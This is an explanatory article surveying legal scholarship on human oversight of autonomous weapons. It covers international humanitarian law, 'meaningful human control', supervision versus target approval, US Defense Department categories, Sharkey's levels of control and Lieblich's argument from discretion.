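# Human oversight of autonomous weapons: how legal scholars assess supervision and authorization

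## What are autonomous weapons, and which rules of war apply to their use?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, such as landmines and shipboard guns that fire on incoming missiles, and are now investing in mobile ones that search an area for targets. Lawyers disagree about whether a person must approve each target, whether it is enough for a person to watch and be able to stop the weapon, or whether a sound decision to activate it is sufficient. The answer depends on what happens between activation and strike, and on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict.

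### How the weapon selects a target

The definition specifies what the weapon does, but not how engineers build it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view" and trace it through documents by the US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many scholars. The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation that works to prevent suffering in armed conflict, in part by promoting the laws of war. These bodies disagree sharply about regulation, so it helps that they are discussing roughly the same weapons.

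The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals in the surroundings. The weapon strikes when these readings match a target profile, which is a stored, generalized description of a type of target. The profile might be the radar signature of a class of warship, or the shape and infrared signature of a kind of military vehicle.

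Suppose an officer launches a drone to patrol a valley for an hour, with an air-defence radar as its target profile. The officer knows what type of object should trigger the drone, but not which radar will do so, when, or who will be standing beside it. This gap in the user's knowledge creates the legal difficulty, and it can exist without sophisticated software. Someone who lays a pressure mine, whose whole target profile is weight, has the same gap, so the ICRC treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Its other examples include active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Lundgren and Wood add anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions.

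According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons other than mines against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. The organisation also sees these limits loosening as militaries add artificial intelligence to targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets.

The US definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes those that an operator can override, provided they can select and engage targets without further input. It excludes weapons that cannot fire until a person has approved the particular target.

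### Guided missiles, targeting software and the limits of the definition

Many weapons steer themselves without being autonomous in this sense. A pilot who releases a laser-guided bomb at a bridge has chosen the bridge, and the guidance only helps the bomb get there. The ICRC therefore excludes weapons whose autonomy lies solely in navigation or in "locking on" to a target already defined by a person. The same type of weapon can count as autonomous in one use but not in another. An anti-radiation missile arguably counts when it searches for any radar that starts transmitting, but not when a pilot fires it at a radar whose position is known.

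The ICRC also excludes decision-support software from its definition of autonomous weapons. This software analyses surveillance data and may recommend targets to military staff, but a person still decides whether to strike. The distinction is formal and is a poor guide to how much thought the person gives the decision, because an officer who accepts a recommendation within seconds has selected the target just as much as one who spends an hour on it.

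Some scholars and governments have wanted a narrower definition. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard define the weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon which alters its own programming could never pass the legal tests for new weapons, so this definition would settle the legal argument in advance. Their objection goes somewhat too far, since Taddeo and Blanchard make the power to change the system's rules optional, and any running computer program changes its internal states. Lundgren and Wood also complain that the standard view is so broad that it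 covers both a landmine and a missile-armed drone. They grant, though, that this breadth may be useful for discussing basic concerns about control and oversight, because neither weapon requires a human decision between activation and strike.

Governments discuss these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group discusses autonomous weapons and drafts possible rules by consensus. The parties agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported, after a dispute over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage".

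### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law does not explicitly mention autonomous weapons, except in its rules on mines, but its general rules on attacks still apply to them. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an expert group's draft, records provisional consensus that these rules apply and that the law places its obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The main written source of the rules on attacks is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions.

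Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature. Other objects meet it only through their location, purpose or use, and can stop meeting it quickly. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian vehicle that an army uses to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only during that use. Soldiers also stop being lawful targets when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless, because they are then *hors de combat* (out of the fight).

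Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Bombing a crowded market to destroy one parked army lorry would break the rule. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee, not on the actual outcome. Foreseeable harm includes indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power after a strike on the grid. The law provides no formula for weighing civilian lives against military gain, and two conscientious commanders may judge the same case differently.

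Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. A commander who can destroy a bridge equally well at noon or at night, when nobody is crossing it, should do so at night. Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I places the central duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful, a duty known as target verification. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian losses, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* separately lists duties to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, to warn civilians in advance where circumstances permit, and to choose the least dangerous of several equivalent objectives. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors.

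Much of the scholarly dispute about oversight concerns those words about planning and deciding. The duties fall on people, but the wording leaves open how specific the decision must be and how close to the strike it must come. The dispute extends to states that have not joined the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel. Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, still obliges them to take certain precautions, as a speaker explained at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021). The same speaker described the duty as continuous, usually running until the attack is carried out and sometimes through it.

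Some target profiles fit these rules better than others. A profile built on the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, and a submarine remains a military objective wherever it goes. A profile for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have adopted would also match trucks full of fleeing civilians. The difficulty is even greater with people. The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The two movements may look much alike in sensor readings, although the law protects only the first soldier. These examples do not prove that the weapons are unlawful in general, but they show that the legal risk depends heavily on the type of target and the surroundings, and that a figure for a weapon's accuracy means little without that information.

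Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers therefore need to predict how an autonomous weapon will behave in its normal or expected conditions of use. They must review the weapon again if machine learning or any other change affects how it selects or engages targets.

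### The origin of "meaningful human control"

None of these rules states how much control a person must have over a weapon. In April 2013, Article 36, a British organisation named after the article on weapons reviews, proposed a phrase for such a standard.

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to British policy. A minister had assured Parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and considered this entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. The two statements are compatible if "human control" means only setting a mission's parameters. Article 36 pointed out that nobody envisages a weapon with less human involvement than that, and argued that this level of involvement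 was clearly not enough.

The organisation asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and named three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for treating an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. One attack could include several target objects, but control would no longer be meaningful if a weapon went on to carry out multiple attacks that each needed fresh consideration.

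The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported that the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war". Many states welcomed the idea at a meeting of the Convention in May 2014. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), defined fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without such control.

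UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that people were already dropping "over individual attacks" from the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", so that some meant control over the weapon and others control over its critical functions. They also disagreed about what counted as control. Some thought an operator had to make every decision to attack a given target, while others thought that good design and reliable performance could provide control. UNIDIR did not think the lack of a definition ruled out using the term, since treaties also leave terms such as "unnecessary suffering" undefined. But it recorded a warning from the analyst Paul Scharre that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed set of minimum standards.

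Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Heather Roff's 2016 briefing paper with Richard Moyes of Article 36, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, explained that the details had been left open to encourage discussion and agreement. The paper based meaningful human control on two premises that few people would reject. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button at a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. How much more a person must do was left for negotiation.

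Roff was more impatient in a later essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL), *Magnifying human confusion*, about how people understood "meaningful human control". Moyes, who coined the phrase, had privately called it a "political concept" for bringing states to the negotiating table. Roff complained that many people had since taken it to require a person to fire every shot, when it concerned the processes and rules through which people govern the use of force. The 2013 paper partly supports Roff's reading, since it calls for a human action to start each attack but allows an attack to cover more than one object. Roff also argued that the American alternative, "appropriate human judgment", means essentially the same thing. Governments have not agreed on either phrase. The expert group's draft of December 2025 uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the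 ICRC was still calling for "meaningful human control" in November 2026, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

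## How does supervising a weapon differ from authorizing its attacks?

Supervision and target approval differ mainly in what happens when the operator does nothing, even when they involve the same drone, operator and screen. Under target approval, the weapon finds a possible target and strikes only if a person approves it. Under supervision, the weapon strikes unless the person watching it stops the attack.

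In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey (2018) objects to supervision partly because, he argues, an attack that proceeds unless someone intervenes undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars critical of autonomous weapons. Under one such presumption, in Additional Protocol I, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Suppose a supervisor cannot tell whether the people around a radar are soldiers or farm workers, and is still deciding when the time to intervene runs out. The weapon strikes, even though the supervisor's doubt meant the people should have been treated as civilians. Engineers could program the weapon to hold fire when its sensor readings match the target profile poorly, but that would help only with doubts that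 show up in those readings. The supervisor's own doubt would still have no effect unless the supervisor ordered the weapon to stop.

### What the default changes in practice

An approver who studies a picture for two minutes may lose the target, whereas a supervisor who takes that long may find that the weapon has already struck, because the supervisor has only the time between the weapon's warning and its strike. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a policy directive on autonomy in weapons, describes a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This wording sets no minimum time and allows for some damage before the operator steps in.

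Speed is also the best argument for supervision. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it goes through every step from search to firing without operator input during the engagement. If a person had to approve each shot at an incoming missile, the crew could die because approval came late or not at all. The safer default therefore depends on what the weapon fires at and who is nearby.

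The two roles also require different information. An approver needs grounds for striking a particular target, so the weapon must send back information about it. A supervisor needs to notice reasons to stop an attack, possibly while watching several weapons whose engagements mostly look normal. If both rely on the same video feed and it is too blurred to interpret, the approver can withhold approval, but the supervisor has no particular reason to intervene and the strike proceeds. The Department of Defense requires interfaces that show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, and that give clear feedback on the system's status, but an interface could do this without showing that a family has just parked beside the radar.

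The difference between supervising a weapon and authorizing its attacks grows when communications fail. If jamming cuts the radio link, a weapon that needs target approval during flight holds fire, but a supervised weapon may keep attacking with nobody able to stop it, unless its designers made it hold fire when the link is lost. Such failures are a practical concern. The remote control of Russia's Uran-9 combat robot often malfunctioned in Syria, according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025).

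Jamming also gives armed forces a reason to do without the link. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that can operate where jamming blocks radio control and can reportedly select and attack targets by itself. It also discusses a 2021 UN report on Libya, which described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to the operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. The missing connection rules out target approval during that part of the flight, but an operator could have chosen the target before losing contact.

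Before 2023, the US Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications were lost or degraded, the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorized human operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive omits this requirement. The practical change may be small, because the directive still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. The department also retains a broader rule that any of these weapons must end an engagement or obtain further operator input if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its commander intended.

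Target approval protects well against an absent operator but much less well against a hasty one. An operator who falls asleep blocks every strike under target approval and none under supervision. But an operator who taps "approve" at every prompt lets through nearly as many mistakes as a sleeping supervisor. This is an extreme form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

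### Two decisions that share the word "authorization"

Authorization is a human decision without which the weapon applies no force. A person can authorize force by approving a target, or by launching or switching on a weapon that will then select its own targets. Only the person who approves a target knows which object the weapon will hit.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "select". Sari contrasts an operator who sends a weapon against a target chosen beforehand with one who tells it to find members of a category, such as enemy vehicles with certain features. In the second case, "target selection" might include the operator's choice of category, so that the human and the machine select the target together. Or it might mean only the weapon's discovery of a particular vehicle, which would make selection fully automated but leave out the human contribution. An army and its critics can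 therefore disagree about whether humans select such a weapon's targets without either side saying anything false.

The same misunderstanding affects arguments about planning. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, criticize a Dutch approach in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. They argue that the approach helps little with targets of opportunity, which planners do not yet know about, and is deeply problematic where civilians are present. But they accept that planners do make the targeting decision when the planners know a military objective exists and can map it with reasonable certainty.

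That concession suggests that the two decisions do not differ in timing. A commander who orders a missile strike on one known bunker at noon has approved a target, even if the missile arrives at dusk. Launching a munition at noon to hunt for any radar until dusk is instead an activation decision, because the commander has not chosen a particular radar. The approval of the bunker can go out of date, for instance if civilians take shelter there in the afternoon, but it applied to that bunker from the start.

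For some munitions, activation is the last human decision. The Lieber Institute describes munitions that select a target after activation and cannot return, and suggests that human control over activation makes accountability relatively easy to establish. This argument is convincing about who launched the weapon, but less convincing about what that person could have known about the eventual target.

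Armed forces can also combine supervision and authorization. Using a supervised weapon always begins with a decision to activate it, and an operator who has approved a target may keep the power to call off the strike. Sharkey requires a way to suspend the attack rapidly even when a human has deliberated about the target. A proper description of an attack has to specify whether anyone approved the particular target and whether anyone could still stop the weapon afterwards.

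### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists usually discuss these arrangements in terms of a "loop", the repeated process by which a system senses, decides and acts. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces this engineering term to a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without one. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, takes the military definitions from a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch. With a human "in the loop", a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", it does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human "out of the loop", it does both without any human input or interaction.

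In principle, a human in the loop approves targets, a human on the loop supervises, and a human out of the loop has no role after activation. In practice, people define the loop differently. DiNapoli illustrates this with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers the whole activity of driving, but on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance, which the driver monitors. The US Air Force's planned unmanned "wingmen" raise the same difficulty. A former Air Force secretary compared the pilot of the crewed aircraft to someone "calling plays" for them, which might place the pilot in the loop or on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who gives only an initial order as out of the loop.

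In *Losing control of our humanity*, an article for the Catalan peace institute ICIP, Sharkey raised a similar concern that "in the loop" could mean pressing a button to start an attack or merely programming a weapon for its mission. Two governments could both promise to keep a human in the loop, but one could mean that a person approves targets and the other that a person decides to activate the weapon.

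DiNapoli also argues that the labels set no threshold for the quality of human involvement and poorly describe the relationship between people and complex machines. DiNapoli adds that the labels draw attention away from earlier human work, and so encourage policymakers simply to insert a person somewhere in the process. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to replace the labels with "meaningful human control", which has problems too.

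Of these problems, where the loop begins and ends seems the easiest to fix. Most of the ambiguity disappears if a writer specifies that the loop runs from the detection of a particular target to the strike on it. The complaint about quality is harder to answer, because "in the loop" can describe both an operator with ten minutes of live video, a map of nearby houses and the authority to refuse, and an operator with five seconds and a red box around a grey shape. Only the first is in a good position to judge whether the strike is lawful.

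The vocabulary has also misled people about American policy. DiNapoli recounts that in 2021 a US colonel who worked on defences against drones told reporters, "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". But the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025) still listed the supposed requirement for a human in the loop among the myths about the directive. The colonel may have been right, because he was speaking about rules of engagement, which can be stricter than general policy.

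### The Pentagon's three categories

The US directive defines types of weapon instead of loops. The first type, the autonomous weapon system, follows the standard definition and needs no further intervention by an "operator" after activation. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the earlier version referred to a "human operator". The Pentagon dropped "human" but defined an operator as a person, so a computer program cannot fill the role.

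An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets its operators intervene and end engagements, including when the weapon fails. The Department of Defense still classifies it as autonomous. This fits the analysis based on what a weapon does by default, because a weapon that strikes unless someone stops it does not require the operator's authorization.

The third category, the semi-autonomous weapon system, covers weapons intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target, but the operator must still decide which targets to engage.

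The boundary depends heavily on what counts as a specific target group. The Department of Defense's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft and a particular formation of tanks. A general class, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. A munition sent against the tanks now crossing a certain bridge is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any tank of that model is autonomous. Just Security tests this line with a swarm of drones that a brigade launches at a tank formation twenty minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft saw it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do, they come close to hunting a general class of target, even though the operator originally chose a particular group.

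The word "intended" in the definition makes the category depend on use as well as hardware. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", and they can reportedly complete a whole mission on their own. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision to engage once a drone has identified a possible target. The same drone could therefore be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in one unit and a semi-autonomous weapon in another, and inspecting the aircraft alone would not reveal which.

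These definitions may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an updated directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026.

### Sharkey's five levels of control

Sharkey offers a finer scale, adapted from research on how people supervise machines. The table lists its levels with Sharkey's verdict on each, and adds the arrangement that each level corresponds to.

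| Level | The software's part | The human's part | Arrangement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not choose the target | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Target approval | Ideal |
| 2 | Provides a list of targets | Chooses which to attack | Target approval | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack | Target approval | Unacceptable |
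| 4 | Selects a target | Has limited time to veto the attack | Supervision | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Selects a target and starts the attack | None after activation | Activation decision only | Unacceptable |

At level 3, an attack needs human approval, while at level 4 it goes ahead unless a human vetoes it. Sharkey considers even level 3 unacceptable because of automation bias: a person who sees only the computer's choice tends to trust it and stop looking for contrary evidence. Sharkey therefore argues that human approval is not enough, and that the person must also have enough time, be aware of the target area and take an active part in the decision.

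The scale combines several kinds of change. From level 1 to level 3, the software takes over more of the search for a target. At level 4 the weapon no longer needs a human's approval to attack and will go ahead unless a human stops it, and at level 5 humans can no longer stop it. Sharkey's definition of level 4 also includes a shortage of time, which makes that level easier to reject. A supervisor with ten minutes to stop a slow-moving weapon has no obvious place on the scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini drop the time limit when they adapt the levels, and describe level 4 as supervision by a human who can override the weapon's choices and abort the attack. They also specify that at level 5 the weapon acts on goals that people set during planning or activation, a human decision that Sharkey's phrase "without human involvement" leaves out.

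The American categories fit Sharkey's scale only roughly. Just Security matches "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, which would place the first group at levels 1 to 3 and the second at level 4. But the Pentagon would also call a missile semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a particular formation of tanks and it then selects among them without further authorization. That missile resembles level 1 if the relevant decision is to attack the formation, but level 5 if it is to attack a particular tank.

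### One munition at all five levels

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s. According to Just Security, it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Suppose a crew launches a similar munition, equipped with a radio receiver, a camera and a data link, to circle over a valley for two hours. Forty minutes later, an enemy air-defence radar on a lorry starts transmitting beside a row of houses, while another radar from the same unit is transmitting from an empty ridge.

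At Level 1, the operator notices the signals, points the camera at each source and sees the houses beside the lorry. The operator spends four minutes checking who might be nearby and what each radar contributes to the enemy's defences, then chooses the radar on the ridge and orders the munition to dive. The operator has decided what to attack, whether to attack it and when, and can still call off the dive.

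At **Level 2**, the software detects the signals and lists three possible targets: the lorry, the radar on the ridge and a weak signal that might come from a civilian weather station. The operator compares them for a minute or two, then picks the radar or rejects all three. The software has determined which options the operator considers. If it also ranks the lorry first, a hurried operator may accept that choice, which is why Sharkey finds ranked lists particularly worrying.

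At **Level 3**, the software selects the lorry and sends its picture to the operator, who approves or refuses the strike. A refusal protects the houses. But the operator may never learn about the radar on the ridge, and so may be unable to apply the rule that attackers should choose the least dangerous of several equivalent objectives.

At level 4, the software selects the lorry and starts a fifteen-second countdown on the operator's screen. The operator can stop the attack during the countdown, but if they hesitate, look away or cannot make out the houses, the munition dives. The strike required only one human decision, which was to launch the munition forty minutes earlier.

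At level 5, the crew choose the target profile, the search area and the two-hour limit before launch, then have no further part in the attack. When the lorry's radar starts transmitting, the munition matches the signal to its profile and dives, and nobody looks at the houses. The crew could have reduced the danger by excluding the village from the search area, but only if they had known or suspected that a radar might appear there. Long flights make such predictions harder, so Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering as a reason to require more human control.

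Suppose an ambulance stops beside the lorry just before the munition dives. At levels 1 to 4, an operator might see it and hold back or intervene, although at level 4 there are only seconds to do so. At level 5, nobody can intervene. Supervision thus adds to an activation decision the ability to respond to facts that did not exist at launch, but this ability depends on the link. If the enemy jams the link at minute 39, the munition keeps circling at levels 1 to 3 until its two hours run out. At level 4 it attacks the lorry as it would at level 5, unless its designers made it hold fire when it loses contact.

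## Why do some scholars hold that a human must decide every attack?

Some scholars hold that a person must decide on each attack, whatever the outcome. They would object to the munition over the valley even if it destroyed the radar and harmed nobody in the houses. But they differ over what counts as deciding. Some require a person to approve the target, while others would accept a supervisor who could have stopped the strike. The argument from the wording of the law may require only a well-informed decision to activate the weapon.

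### Duties that only people can hold

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places duties on those who plan or decide upon attacks, and in the legal sense only people can do that. States and armed groups are abstract entities, as the ICRC points out, so the law takes effect only through people's decisions and actions. A machine has no legal duties and makes no legal judgments, so commanders cannot delegate judgments about distinction, proportionality and precautions to a weapon.

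Article 36, Richard Moyes's organisation, has argued that machines "do not make 'legal judgments'" and that their calculations are not equivalent to human deliberation within a society, as quoted in *CCW Report*, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the UN talks. The legal scholar Dustin Lewis argues along similar lines. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out some technical tasks in targeting, but it insists that a human must judge whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. For instance, software may report that a signal matches an air-defence radar, but an officer must still decide whether that report is reliable enough in that terrain.

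One can accept all of this and still deny that a human must judge each target separately. The officer who launches the munition decides upon an attack. If the officer has good grounds to believe that any air-defence radar in the valley is a lawful target, and that striking it would not cause excessive harm, a human has made the legal judgment about a whole class of targets before launch. Other lawyers go further and read Article 57 as allowing commanders to leave even target verification to a machine.

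In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that autonomous weapons do not "decide" anything, because they only carry out targeting rules that people have given them. If so, people cannot delegate a legal judgment to a weapon by launching it, and unless a human made that judgment beforehand, nobody did.

The dispute, then, is whether a judgment made beforehand can be good enough. The ICRC thinks it sometimes can, if the user assesses every possible strike at activation, which requires tight limits on the weapon. An officer could probably meet this standard with the submarine profile, but not with the one for utility trucks. In the ICRC's version of the argument from the law's wording, a person who can foresee what the weapon will do may therefore activate it without approving each target. The same argument supports a ban on weapons whose effects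 nobody can adequately predict. Article 36 is stricter because it also demands control over "individual attacks". The Protocol does not specify how many targets one attack may include.

Some critics also argue that machines cannot classify people and objects as the law requires. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that soldiers recognize other people's intentions partly by understanding their emotions, which a machine cannot do. Heller replies that soldiers often don't need to know anyone's intentions, because they may attack enemy troops on the basis of their uniforms, and machines recognize clothing well. Heller cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people do. This is weak evidence about combat, where mud or a wall may hide most of a uniform and the person wearing it may be trying to surrender.

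Diego Mauri, an international lawyer, argues more generally that the classification objection cannot justify the permanent rule its supporters want, because better technology could overcome it. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, advise campaigners to put human dignity first because of the same weakness. Mauri's reply works against the claim that machines classify targets badly, but not against the claim about who holds the legal duties, since a weapon that never misclassified anything would still have no duties under the Protocol.

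### Fresh discretion in every case

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti wanted an argument that better technology could not so easily defeat. As Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, describe the debate, one side judges the weapons by their results and the other would prohibit them even if the results were good. They find neither side's reasoning satisfactory, and turn instead to administrative law, which governs how public authorities make decisions about individuals. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, presented the argument to governments in Geneva. It has four premises and a conclusion:

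1. Most modern wars set a state against an armed group, often in territory where no accountable government protects the population. The attacking state exercises power over individuals there, much as a public authority does at home.
2. A public authority must exercise discretion. It has to consider each case on its own facts and may not bind itself in advance.
3. In war, this duty continues throughout an attack, up to the last moment before someone pulls the trigger. The Protocol's requirement of "constant care" to spare civilians reflects it.
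4. A weapon that follows programmed rules cannot reflect on its own reasoning, so it cannot exercise discretion. Whoever launches it has bound that discretion in advance.
5. Such a weapon must therefore not make the final decision to target or kill.

The second premise is familiar from ordinary government. A town council that refuses every application for a market stall from one street without reading the forms has failed to exercise discretion, even if most of the refusals would have been right anyway. Lieblich justifies this rule by arguing that officials owe each person the respect of considering that person's case, and that nobody can foresee enough of a complicated world to settle every case in advance.

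The first premise is more controversial, because a state does not govern the enemy's civilians as it governs its own. Lieblich answers that all people have equal moral worth, so a state must grant foreign civilians certain minimum standards of treatment that it would always observe at home. European data protection law, for example, already gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated processing. Lieblich doubts that states which protect their own citizens in this way may expose others to automated decisions about life and death. The comparison has some moral force, but Lieblich concedes that international humanitarian law does not refer directly to administrative law principles. Its requirement of "constant care" could mean continuous discretion about each target, or only that armed forces must stay careful throughout an operation.

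Lieblich also rejects the objection that humans already exercise the required discretion when they program or launch the weapon. Programmers exercise their discretion too early, because the duty applies in real time. Lieblich argues that a commander who cannot predict how the weapon will behave does not properly exercise discretion by launching it. If the commander can predict its behaviour exactly, the weapon must be too simple to meet the law's complex standards. Programming the weapon to stop in difficult situations would not help, because recognizing such a situation itself takes discretion.

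The dilemma is persuasive for a crowded town but much less so for the open sea. A simple, predictable weapon can satisfy complex rules if its surroundings are simple enough, as a torpedo does when the only large metal object within range is an enemy submarine. Lieblich replies that such settings are rare in modern war, and also argues that even enemy soldiers may be owed some discretion, since they may have surrendered or might be easy to capture. But Lieblich acknowledges that the law has traditionally allowed attacks on soldiers because of their status, and that a duty to capture them where possible may still be a proposal for changing the law.

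Like an autonomous weapon, an artillery shell cannot exercise discretion after firing, but Lieblich considers the time before impact too short for this to matter. An autonomous weapon may search for hours while the situation changes. Landmines also wait a long time, and Lieblich accepts that they may be unlawful for the same reason. Lieblich adds that commanders know mines are crude and tend to restrict their use, but a sophisticated weapon may tempt them to rely on its apparent discretion instead of their own.

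Bassok (2020) makes the most damaging objection in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, arguing that Lieblich and Benvenisti misunderstand what a soldier's order is. Bassok borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that an order is an "exclusionary" reason, one that tells people not to act on their own weighing of the other reasons. A gunner ordered to fire on a grid square is not supposed to reconsider whether the attack is a good idea. Soldiers must disobey only manifestly unlawful orders, which they can recognize without applying the tests of administrative law. Bassok argues that if lawyers had cleared every order in advance, the difference that Lieblich and Benvenisti see between soldiers and autonomous weapons would disappear. Bassok believes that emotion would still distinguish them, because a soldier may be horrified by an order that the lawyers approved and refuse it.

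This objection shows that the law does not expect everyone who pulls a trigger to exercise full discretion. It is weaker against a modest version of the argument, which assigns that discretion to the chain of command as a whole. Someone in that chain chose the grid square, usually not long before the gunner fired, and could have cancelled the order, whereas no one in it chose the lorry that the munition found forty minutes after launch.

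The fourth premise may also become less persuasive as technology advances, because Lieblich limits it to weapons that lack human-like "metacognition", the ability to think about one's own thinking. A machine that could revise its own reasoning in the light of new facts would weaken the premise. The argument would then depend on whether the law requires this kind of reasoning from any competent source or specifically from a human being, and settling that would mean returning to the wording of Article 57 or relying on dignity.

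Lieblich concludes that humans should make the final targeting decisions "when human lives are affected". In practice, this means a human must approve the target, because a supervisor who watches a countdown and does nothing has not considered the case and reached a decision. But Lieblich suggests that a system people can significantly adjust until the last minute may not be autonomous at all, so very close supervision might be enough. The argument amounts to a ban on weapons that select whom to kill without such involvement. It does not obviously apply to a ship's gun that shoots down an unmanned missile over empty water.

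### The dignity of the person who is targeted

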